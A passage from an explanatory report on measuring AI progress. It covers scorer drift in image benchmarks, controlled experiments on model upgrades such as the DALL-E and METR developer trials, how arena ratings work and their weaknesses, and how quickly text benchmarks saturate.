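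Drift hides some of the progress between generations. From the first model in the table to the last, the pass rate rose by 51 points according to people but by only 31 according to the scorer, so the scorer missed about two fifths of the improvement. It missed most in the latest step, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, where people's ratings rose by 16 points and the scorer's by 6. Someone relying on GenEval would have concluded that progress was slowing much more than it was. They would also have ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 6 points below Qwen-Image, although people rated it slightly higher. These errors are far larger than the gains of two or three points on GenEval that researchers often report as progress.

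The drift also hid the benchmark's saturation. With expanded prompts, people passed 96.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures, while the scorer passed 82.1%. A later check of a different system also suggests that the scorer rejects correct images. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on a method for improving image models' accuracy, had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 images that GenEval's scorer had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct. The check covered only failed images, so it could not find any that the scorer had wrongly passed. Developers still publish GenEval scores. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on an open image model, includes them for continuity with older work but notes that they don't reliably track what modern models can do.

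### A harder test and a new scorer

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each, where an element is an object, a property, a number or a relation. One of the longest describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. People judged each element separately for half of the prompts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of the elements right but only 31.0% of the complete prompts, compared with 33.7% and 2.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Over the same three years, the first score rose by a factor of 2.5 and the second by a factor of 12. Most of the difference comes from compounding errors, as with Marcus's long prompts. If errors were independent, a model that got 84.4% of elements right would complete about 36% of the prompts in this test.

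Compounding can also make steady progress look like acceleration. If four successive models got 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of elements right, with independent errors, they would get every element right in about 7%, 13%, 27% and 52% of prompts on GenEval 2's mix of lengths. The gain in fully correct prompts would roughly double each time, even though each model improved by the same 10 points on individual elements.

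GenEval 2 also has a new scorer. A vision model answers one question about each element of the prompt, and the scorer combines the probabilities the model gives to the right answers. If one image is right and another wrong, it scores the right one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a scorer that uses a single question about the whole prompt.

The new scorer's results are not pass rates, however. It gives Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a score of 44.6, while people passed 2.5% and 31.0% of their images, respectively. It therefore overstates the progress between these two models, which GenEval's old scorer understated.

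Replacing object detectors with vision models does not end drift either. Kamath and colleagues tested three vision models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, as judges. When asked a single question about the whole prompt, each model was accurate on images from generators older than it and less accurate on images from newer ones. Asking about each element of the prompt reduced this effect, but the researchers warn that drift could return over a longer period.

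Detectors can still work if researchers update them. Elfatairy and colleagues built a scorer from newer detectors and compared it with eight vision models on 600 images. Only one of the eight, a model about 26 times the scorer's size, agreed better with people on which images were fully correct. The problem with GenEval was mainly the age of its scorer, so scores are comparable over time only if someone keeps checking the scorer against people's judgments.

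### Relations, negation and numbers

One way to avoid drift is to have people judge every image. In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024), a team of Harvard psychologists did this for three abilities that children acquire early. In the study, 178 people saw grids of 18 images and clicked on every image that matched the prompt. The images came from DALL-E 3 and, in one experiment, from another system. For most tests, the researchers told ChatGPT not to reword the prompts, to test the image model alone.

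For relations, they used 35 prompts such as "a potato under a spoon". On average, 45% of participants said a DALL-E 3 image matched its prompt, compared with 17% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts in an earlier study. DALL-E 3 did better when the prompt's phrases were common in books, which suggests it was partly reproducing familiar arrangements. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. The researchers reused the prompts from the DALL-E 2 study, with some rewording, and DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation. But it did worse when they swapped the roles, as in a rabbit chasing a tiger, or combined two relations in one prompt.

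The negation prompts asked for "something that is not" a given object, such as a snail. DALL-E 3 nearly always drew the object, so only 12% of participants saw a match. That rose to 41% when ChatGPT was free to reword the prompt. Rewording probably worked best when ChatGPT replaced the unwanted object with another, such as an apple in place of a potato, but it did so only about 13% of the time. In the number prompts, agreement fell from about 75% for one object to 9% for six, with a sharp drop at four.

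These figures describe a model that OpenAI replaced in ChatGPT in March 2025. Researchers have used different tests of the same abilities on later models, so only rough comparisons are possible. Qwen-Image drew 99% of the objects in GenEval 2 but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time.

Image models still struggle with negation. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of prompts, such as a desk with a lamp and a desk without one. Vision models rated from 0 to 1 how clearly the lamp appeared in each image, and the score was the first rating minus the second. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09, and three open models scored below 0.04. These scores understate the models' ability, because the average rating was only about 0.64 even when the prompt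 asked for the object. Still, the object clearly appeared in both images in 8% to 19% of pairs, depending on the model. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that accuracy fell from 85% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31% for prompts like "a non-red cup".

Image models become much less accurate at producing a requested number of objects as that number rises. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on requests for up to 100 objects. A perfect count scored 1, and a count off by half the requested number scored 0.5. The best commercial system scored below 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100. The OpenAI images came from DALL-E 3. Using any one detector instead of the three combined shifted the overall scores by at least 0.10, and human counters often disagreed with one another above 50 objects.

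### Current models on tests that are still hard

The scores of current image models depend mostly on how hard the test is. GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, scored 74.6% on GenExam, a set of drawing tasks from school and university subjects, but only 10.2% on GenOlympiad. Both scores are the percentage of images that met every requirement.

Tests can also rank the same models differently. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an Alibaba test that covers beauty and creativity as well as accuracy, using 1,000 prompts written with professional artists. The judge is a vision model trained on ratings by 80 art specialists, and its ranking of models closely matched that of experts. GPT-Image-2 came first among 18 models with 64.7 out of 100. *LLaDA-Image* lists the same score for GPT-Image-2 and 59.5 for Google's Nano Banana Pro. But on GenOlympiad, which tests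 only accuracy, Nano Banana Pro scored more than twice as high as GPT-Image-2. The judge there was a Google model, but favoritism is unlikely to explain the lead, because two OpenAI models gave the same answers about 97% of the time on a sample.

The next table follows OpenAI's models through both tests and breaks down their GenOlympiad scores by skill.

| Test | GPT-Image-1 (March 2025) | GPT-Image-1.5 (December 2025) | GPT-Image-2 (April 2026) | GPT-Image-2.5 (September 2026) |
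|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Bench | 54.1 | 59.7 | 64.7 | |
| GenOlympiad, overall | 5.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 14.9 |
| Written text | 11.4 | 10.1 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Space and perspective | 1.3 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| Quantity and precision | 2.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| World knowledge | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

Both tests suggest that OpenAI's image models improved faster after December 2025, but the size of the speedup differs. On Qwen-Image-Bench, the models gained 5.6 points in the first nine months and 5.0 in the next four, so the monthly rate doubled. On GenOlympiad, they gained 0.8 points and then 4.2 over the same periods, so the monthly rate rose about twelvefold. That ratio is unreliable because the first gain amounts to about six images out of roughly 800 and could easily be chance. The GenOlympiad rate then fell slightly, with a gain of 4.7 points in the last five months.

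GenOlympiad is also too hard to separate the older models, which score close to zero, while GenEval, the older test, is too easy to separate the newest. As a result, progress appears to level off on GenEval and speed up on GenOlympiad.

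## Controlled experiments: gains from the model and gains from its users

People who switch to a new model start writing different prompts, so their gains from an upgrade depend on them as well as on the model. Comparing images posted online can't separate the two, because those who try a new model first may be more skilled or more patient than those who stay with the old one. In a controlled experiment, researchers assign people to models at random, which makes the groups alike on average. Any difference in their results must then come from chance or from the model, including any effect it has on how people work.

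### Copying a picture with DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in December 2023 and reported it in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, first circulated under the title *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*. Each of the 1,893 participants saw one of 15 target pictures, such as an architectural photograph, and had 25 minutes to try at least ten times to reproduce it by writing prompts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompt. Participants did not know which system they had, so their expectations of a newer model could not affect their effort. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

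The researchers measured how close an image came to its target with the same cosine as the CLIP score, which has a maximum of 1, but compared two images instead of an image and a prompt. Because the same prompt gives a different image each time, they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the similarities. A second measure, which tracks human perception more closely, gave consistent results.

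Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than those with DALL-E 2, a gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random DALL-E 3 attempt would beat a random DALL-E 2 attempt at the same target about 55% of the time. The experiment had enough attempts, thousands of them, to detect this small difference, but someone who tried each model once could easily have concluded that the older one was better.

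DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average than the other group's, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra length was probably description and not padding. DALL-E 3 users also tended to refine their last prompt instead of starting again. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023), an earlier study of Midjourney users outside the laboratory, found that their prompts grew longer as they went on and shifted toward wording that suited the model, including "magic words" that added no content.

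### The model's share and the users' share

To find out how much the longer prompts mattered, Jahani and colleagues replayed them. They ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, and the other way round. Let *Q*(*m*, *p*) be the average similarity when model *m* runs prompts *p*, with 2 and 3 standing for the two DALL-E versions. The total gain then splits into two parts:

*Q*(3, *p*₃) − *Q*(2, *p*₂) = [*Q*(3, *p*₂) − *Q*(2, *p*₂)] + [*Q*(3, *p*₃) − *Q*(3, *p*₂)].

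The first bracket is the model effect, the gain from running the old prompts on the new model, which was 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The second is the prompting effect, the further gain from prompts written for the new model, which was 0.0079, or 48%. The researchers estimated each figure separately, so the parts don't add up exactly. The second figure is much less certain than the first. Its reported p-value of 0.024 implies a plausible range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so the users' share could be far from half.

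The next table gives all four combinations, in ten-thousandths of similarity above DALL-E 2 with its own prompts.

| Prompts written for | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| DALL-E 3 | 20 | 164 | 144 |

Testing each new release with old prompts would show an improvement of 84, while people who adapted their prompts gained 164. Old prompts therefore understated the improvement by about half. New prompts can overstate it if the old model does worse with them than with prompts that suit it. Here, DALL-E 2 did about as well with the new prompts as with its own, and the difference of 20 could easily be chance. But if the longer prompts had lowered its score to −40, using them on both models would have shown an improvement of 204.

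The equal split is only one way to divide the gain. In the table, better prompts alone added at most 20 and the better model alone added 84. The remaining 60 appeared only when people had both. The published split credits that 60 to the users, but crediting it to the model instead would raise the model's share to 88%.

The same error could affect tests with fixed prompts, such as Alexander's bet, which used prompts from the time of DALL-E 2. OpenAI's own comparison is consistent with this, since DALL-E 3's lead on DrawBench was larger with the expanded prompts than with the short ones.

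### When software rewrites the prompt

In this task, having GPT-4 rewrite participants' prompts removed 58% of the benefit of upgrading from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 (confidence interval 40% to 76%). Participants whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote still outperformed those using DALL-E 2, but by only 0.0069. Their results were no better than those from running the old DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3.

Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and concluded that GPT-4 often added details or changed phrasing in ways that didn't fit the target. Someone trying to copy a photograph of a house, for example, doesn't want a garden added, and can't easily correct for changes to the prompt that they never see. Rewriting was OpenAI's default for developers using DALL-E 3, so leaving it on in a comparison would have made DALL-E 3's improvement at copying pictures look less than half as large.

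### Designing a logo

The split was not equal in a more open task. In mid-2025, the same researchers had 1,857 people design logos for imaginary organizations, such as a family brewery in Vermont whose logo had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. The participants had no target to copy, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 nano judge nearly 21 million pairs of logos and calculated each logo's strength from its wins and losses.

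| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Model's share | 51% | 92.7% |
| Users' share | 48% | 7.2% |
| Effect of rewriting on the gain | 58% smaller | 3% larger (could be chance) |

People again wrote prompts about 25% longer for DALL-E 3, but this time the extra words made little difference, probably because many different logos can satisfy a brief, whereas every correct detail improves a copy of a picture. The judge is a weakness of the logo experiment. The researchers collected human judgments on about 19,000 pairs, but people disagreed too much for these to serve as a check on it. Still, relative to the usual spread of results, the upgrade from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 produced three times as large a gain on one task as on the other, so no single number describes the improvement, even in a well-run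 experiment.

### Measuring pace with many text models

Comparing two models measures only one step of improvement, so *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) estimated a rate by assigning 300 professional translators across 13 language models and a control condition. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

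Merali (2025) then gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models to use on tasks from their professions. Each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. At that rate, work that takes an hour with one year's models would take about 47 minutes with models three years newer. Merali attributed 56% of the gain to greater computing power and 44% to better algorithms. Gains were smaller when the work required the model to use tools.

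This is close to what a measure of pace needs. Minutes form an interval scale, the models have dates, and random assignment rules out the possibility that better workers chose newer models. However, a single yearly figure averages the whole period, so it would be the same whether progress had been steady or had sped up halfway through.

### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known experiment on text models compares working with AI to working without it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran it between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 16 developers worked on large, established open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long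 each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Defining the tasks first matters because AI can inflate other measures of output, for example by producing longer code that does the same job.

Developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each and reported their own times. The researchers used screen recordings to check whether the developers had followed the rules. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer, after adjusting for the difficulty they had forecast. Afterward, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

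The recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, which left the AI less to contribute, and Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code. The finding that generalizes best is that developers misjudged whether the tools saved time, even after using them for weeks on their own work.

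METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial | Developers | Task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
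| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

By then the design had begun to fail, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said they left out tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more reluctant. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

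METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further, saying the data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models. That is plausible, but it rests mainly on what developers told METR, since both new confidence intervals include zero.

### Can repeating the trial measure pace?

Withheld tasks are especially a problem for measuring pace because the bias they cause grows as models improve. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, or 27.5% overall. If the developer withholds those three, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Now suppose a better model saves 80% on six of the tasks. The true saving rises to 50%, but the developer now withholds six tasks, so the trial measures 5% again. In this extreme case, the trials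 would show no progress even though the true saving nearly doubled.

The two METR trials also differ in too many ways to establish a rate of improvement. The central estimate moved by 37 percentage points for the returning developers, but by only 23 when the first trial is compared with the new developers, who came from a wider range of projects. Pay and working habits changed too. Even two perfectly matched trials would measure only one change, which is not enough to show acceleration.

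METR is considering several remedies. It could pay more for shorter and stricter trials, or give everyone the same fixed tasks, though that would be less realistic. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop them from choosing tasks but might drive more of them away. Another option is to compare an older model with a newer one, as the DALL-E and Merali experiments did. Nobody then has to give up AI, and the experiment directly measures the difference between generations.

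Something close to this happened by accident in June 2026, when a US export control order cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 of these developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5, to account for changes that affected everyone. It measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were accepted into the project within a week. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, with a confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The share did not rise after five other model upgrades in 2026 either.

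The title is stronger than the evidence. Before those upgrades, about 95% of the developers' changes were already being accepted, so even a perfect model could have raised the acceptance rate by only about five percentage points. In a sample that Hua checked, the developers had approved 95% of their own changes, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality. The number of accepted changes per week has no such ceiling. It rose by 2.4% after upgrades compared with developers who did not switch, but the interval runs from a fall of 4.9% to a rise of 10.2%, and the count doesn't measure whether people took on harder work.

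METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. This apparent trend comes from a single questionnaire, and the March 2025 figure relies on workers' memories of the same months in which the developers in METR's trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven employees' work with a coding agent. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks for which they used the agent, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

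### Narrow tasks, particular people, late results

Results from different experiments are hard to combine into a long-term trend. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using about five. A trend built from such studies could reflect changes in what researchers measured.

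The measured gain also depends on who takes part. In the picture-copying experiment, the gain from DALL-E 3 was about 0.022 at the bottom of the range of results and about half that at the top. Among Merali's translators, less skilled workers gained four times as much from better models as more skilled ones. A study of experts may therefore show slower progress than a study of beginners, even with the same models.

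Experiments also take time to run and publish. METR's first trial came out in July 2025, a month before GPT-5. The DALL-E experiments took much longer. OpenAI had already replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT when the logo study began. The journal published both experiments in April 2026, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0.

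## Blind preference votes for text and images

Public voting sites collect judgments continuously, unlike controlled experiments, and use the same method for text and images. A user sees two outputs for the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and picks the better one. Software turns the votes into ratings, and developers often quote the gap between a new model's rating and its predecessor's as the size of the improvement.

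### The public arenas

The best-known site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Users type any prompt, compare two anonymous answers, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site then reveals the models' names, and it counts only votes cast before the reveal. Its image board works much the same way. Artificial Analysis runs another image arena, where the site supplies the prompts. According to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*, voters there choose the image that best represents the prompt.

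By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 text models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. Two other Gemini 4 models came next, then Meta's Muse Wonder (1,512) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (1,507). OpenAI had no model in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had been on the leaderboard since September.

OpenAI does much better on images. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranked two versions of GPT-Image-2.5 first and second, with 1,195 and 1,189 points, and GPT-Image-2 third, with 1,171. On November 29, Arena (2026) also ranked GPT-Image-2.5 first for art prompts, with 1,422 points, four more than the newer GPT-Image-2.6.

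### From votes to ratings

A model's raw win rate is a poor measure because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each model *i* a positive strength *π*ᵢ, and the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ).

Software then finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. It can compare two models that were never paired in a vote, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

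Arena first used Elo, the chess system, which updates a rating after every game:

new rating = old rating + *K*(*S* − *P*).

Here *S* is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, *P* is the expected result, and *K* sets the size of the step. With *K* = 10, a model expected to win 64% of the time gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a defeat. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, but it makes ratings depend on the order of the games. A released model usually stays the same, so Arena switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes at once. It still reports scores on Elo's scale, where a rating *R* is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. The chance of winning is then

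*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/400)).

A 100-point lead gives odds of 10^(100/400), or 1.78 to 1, so the higher-rated model wins 1.78/2.78 = 64% of votes. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91% of votes. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the model in 15th place by 34 points, so it would win only about 55% of votes between the two.

Only differences between ratings matter, because the scale's baseline is arbitrary. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-Image-2 at 1,339 and GPT-Image-1.5 at 1,265. By September, the ratings were 1,171 and 1,105, on a scale that fixed another model at 1,000. Both ratings had fallen by more than 150 points, but the gap between them had narrowed only from 74 to 66.

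### What a gap between generations means

In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 79 points over MAI-Image-2.5. At that gap, voters would choose the newer model's image about 61% of the time. In September, Artificial Analysis put the same two models 45 points apart, which lowers that share to 56%. Both figures are valid because each describes how the models compare for particular voters and prompts.

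For the same reason, points on the text and image boards can't be compared. The top score on Arena's text board rose by 76 points between October 2025 and November 2026. On the Artificial Analysis image board, the best model of September 2026 rates 167 points above the best of September 2025, but this doesn't show that image models improved twice as fast. A 100-point lead means a 64% win rate on either board, but voters may have little reason to prefer one of two correct answers to an easy question, while two pictures nearly always look different.

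Easy prompts can hide a large improvement. Suppose a new model wins 80% of votes on demanding prompts and 50% on the rest. If a third of the prompts are demanding, it wins 60% overall and leads by 70 rating points. If only 5.5% are demanding, it leads by about 11. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives these shares for two categories of prompts. About a third count as "hard", and 5.5% meet the stricter "expert" standard, which the site introduced in November 2025 to separate models more sharply.

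### Style, changing prompts and retired models

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that started the arena, added style to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = (*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ) + *γ* × (difference in style).

Here *β* is the logarithm of a model's strength, and *γ* measures how much a feature of style helps any model win. The features are the answer's length and how many headers, lists and bold passages it contains. If longer answers win more often whichever model writes them, the calculation attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model. The correction is imperfect because extra length sometimes improves an answer by adding useful detail. The effect of style also varies by task. Arena turned the correction off by default on its search board in August 2025 after noticing that style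 affected votes differently there.

The prompts change as well. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of the arena's votes and found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Math and coding prompts also became more common. A model that is good at Russian or programming would have gained from these changes without improving.

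This matters most for old models, because the arena stops showing many of them to voters. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model can compare old and new models through shared opponents, but only if the conditions stay the same. To test this, the researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When the prompts shifted from the first kind to the second, retiring a single model halfway through changed the ranking of all four. For the same reason, a rating gap between the original GPT-4 and a current model could be too large or too small.

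A score can also move without any change in the model. GPT-Image-1.5 had 1,264 points on LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) on December 16, 2025, the day the site added it. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) recorded 1,248 in February, and by June 3 Arena (2026) listed it at 1,242. Comparing models by their first-day scores could therefore overstate the gains between generations.

### Private testing and the operators' reply

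Developers can test unreleased models in the arena under code names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The variant Meta made public ranked second. Arena then said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this variant was customized for human preference. The standard Llama 4 Maverick ranked 260th in November 2026.

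Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI developer Cohere, tested this by entering the same Cohere model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores of the identical model were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a developer who can choose between them can still keep the higher one. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect was stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for the gain in its simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena pointed out that this gain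 depended on how widely the researchers had assumed the variants' scores would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in.

A rough calculation supports the lower range. If 27 equally good variants each had a margin of error of ±20 points, similar to that of the model entered twice, the highest scorer would be rated about 20 points too high on average. That matters when the top 15 text models are within 34 points of each other, but it is small compared with the gap between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3.

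Training on arena data could have a larger effect. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data. They trained three versions of a small model with 0%, 30% and 70% arena data and compared them with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 arena prompts. The version with no arena data won 23.5% of the time and the version with 70% won 49.9%, a difference of about 200 points on Elo's scale. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test did not improve. LMArena objected that an AI model, not people, had judged these contests. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at arena-style prompts without gaining knowledge, but not how much a developer would gain on the real leaderboard.

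LMArena also denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a developer could test at once. LMArena did not agree to publish every score and continued to let developers withdraw unreleased models.

Since September 2025, the site has also marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Its April 2026 policy requires written confirmation that the model tested is the one the developer will release, and the site removes the tested model from the board if the two differ (Arena, 2026). Arena also gives less weight to contests between models that appear often and discards votes from people with abnormal voting patterns.

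Some improvements to the voting method make old and new scores harder to compare. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between models, which brought in longer and harder prompts. It found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat, so it corrected for both biases.

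### What the ratings show about pace

Ratings are useful for measuring pace because they have no maximum, and equal differences in rating always mean equal changes in the odds of winning, though not necessarily in capability. A single snapshot also puts every model on one scale. The next table tracks OpenAI's image models on two leaderboards. It gives the ChatGPT release date where that differs from the release date for developers.

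| Model | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | Gain per month | Arena, June 2026 | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | 542 | | | |
| DALL-E 3 (October 2023) | 776 | 13 | 968 | |
| GPT-Image-1 (March 2025) | 1,010 | 14 | 1,115 | 9 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (December 2025) | 1,105 | 11 | 1,242 | 14 |
| GPT-Image-2 (April 2026) | 1,171 | 17 | 1,384 | 36 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (September 2026) | 1,195 | 5 | | |

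GPT-Image-2 scores 395 points higher than DALL-E 3 on one board and 416 points higher on the other, so voters would prefer the newer model by about 10 to 1. The monthly gain roughly quadrupled over the three steps on Arena but changed little on Artificial Analysis. Differences in prompts and voters probably explain much of the difference in pace, and the boards also ran GPT-Image-2 at different quality settings.

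The longer Artificial Analysis series shows no acceleration. DALL-E 3 scored 234 points higher than DALL-E 2, GPT-Image-1 gained another 234, and the three releases since then have added 185. Each of these gains took about a year and a half. The first is the least certain, since OpenAI's raters had put DALL-E 3 only 141 points ahead of DALL-E 2. Artificial Analysis dates DALL-E 2 to September 2022, which would shorten the first period to a year and make the later slowdown look greater.

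OpenAI's series is less useful for measuring progress in text. In November 2026, GPT-5 ranked 113th, below two older models, GPT-4.5 (96th) and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o (101st). Either GPT-5 was no improvement for everyday chat, or voters preferred the older models' style.

Progress at the frontier can instead be measured by the top score on the board, which was 1,451 in October 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, 1,506 in September 2026, according to Arena, and 1,527 that November. The average monthly gain rose from about 5 points to about 10. The scale seems to have been stable between September and November, because none of six models with scores on both dates moved by more than 7 points. The gain before September is harder to trust, since Arena changed its vote filters and its mix of prompts during those 11 months. The later gain covers only about two months and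 comes mostly from one new family of models, Gemini 4. Without it, the top score in November would have been 1,512, only 6 points higher than in September.

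## Text benchmarks and the index that joins them

Arena ratings partly measure what voters like. Most text benchmarks avoid this by using tasks with answers that a grader can check. But no model can score above 100%, and text models now approach that limit so soon that few benchmarks can compare more than two or three generations. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, combines dozens of benchmarks into one index with no maximum.

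### The short life of a benchmark

Models have mastered several difficult tests within about a year. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require a model to work out a rule from a few examples of colored grids. ARC-AGI-3, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, tests how efficiently a model learns in unfamiliar interactive environments. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level math problems.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Months between |
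|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 |

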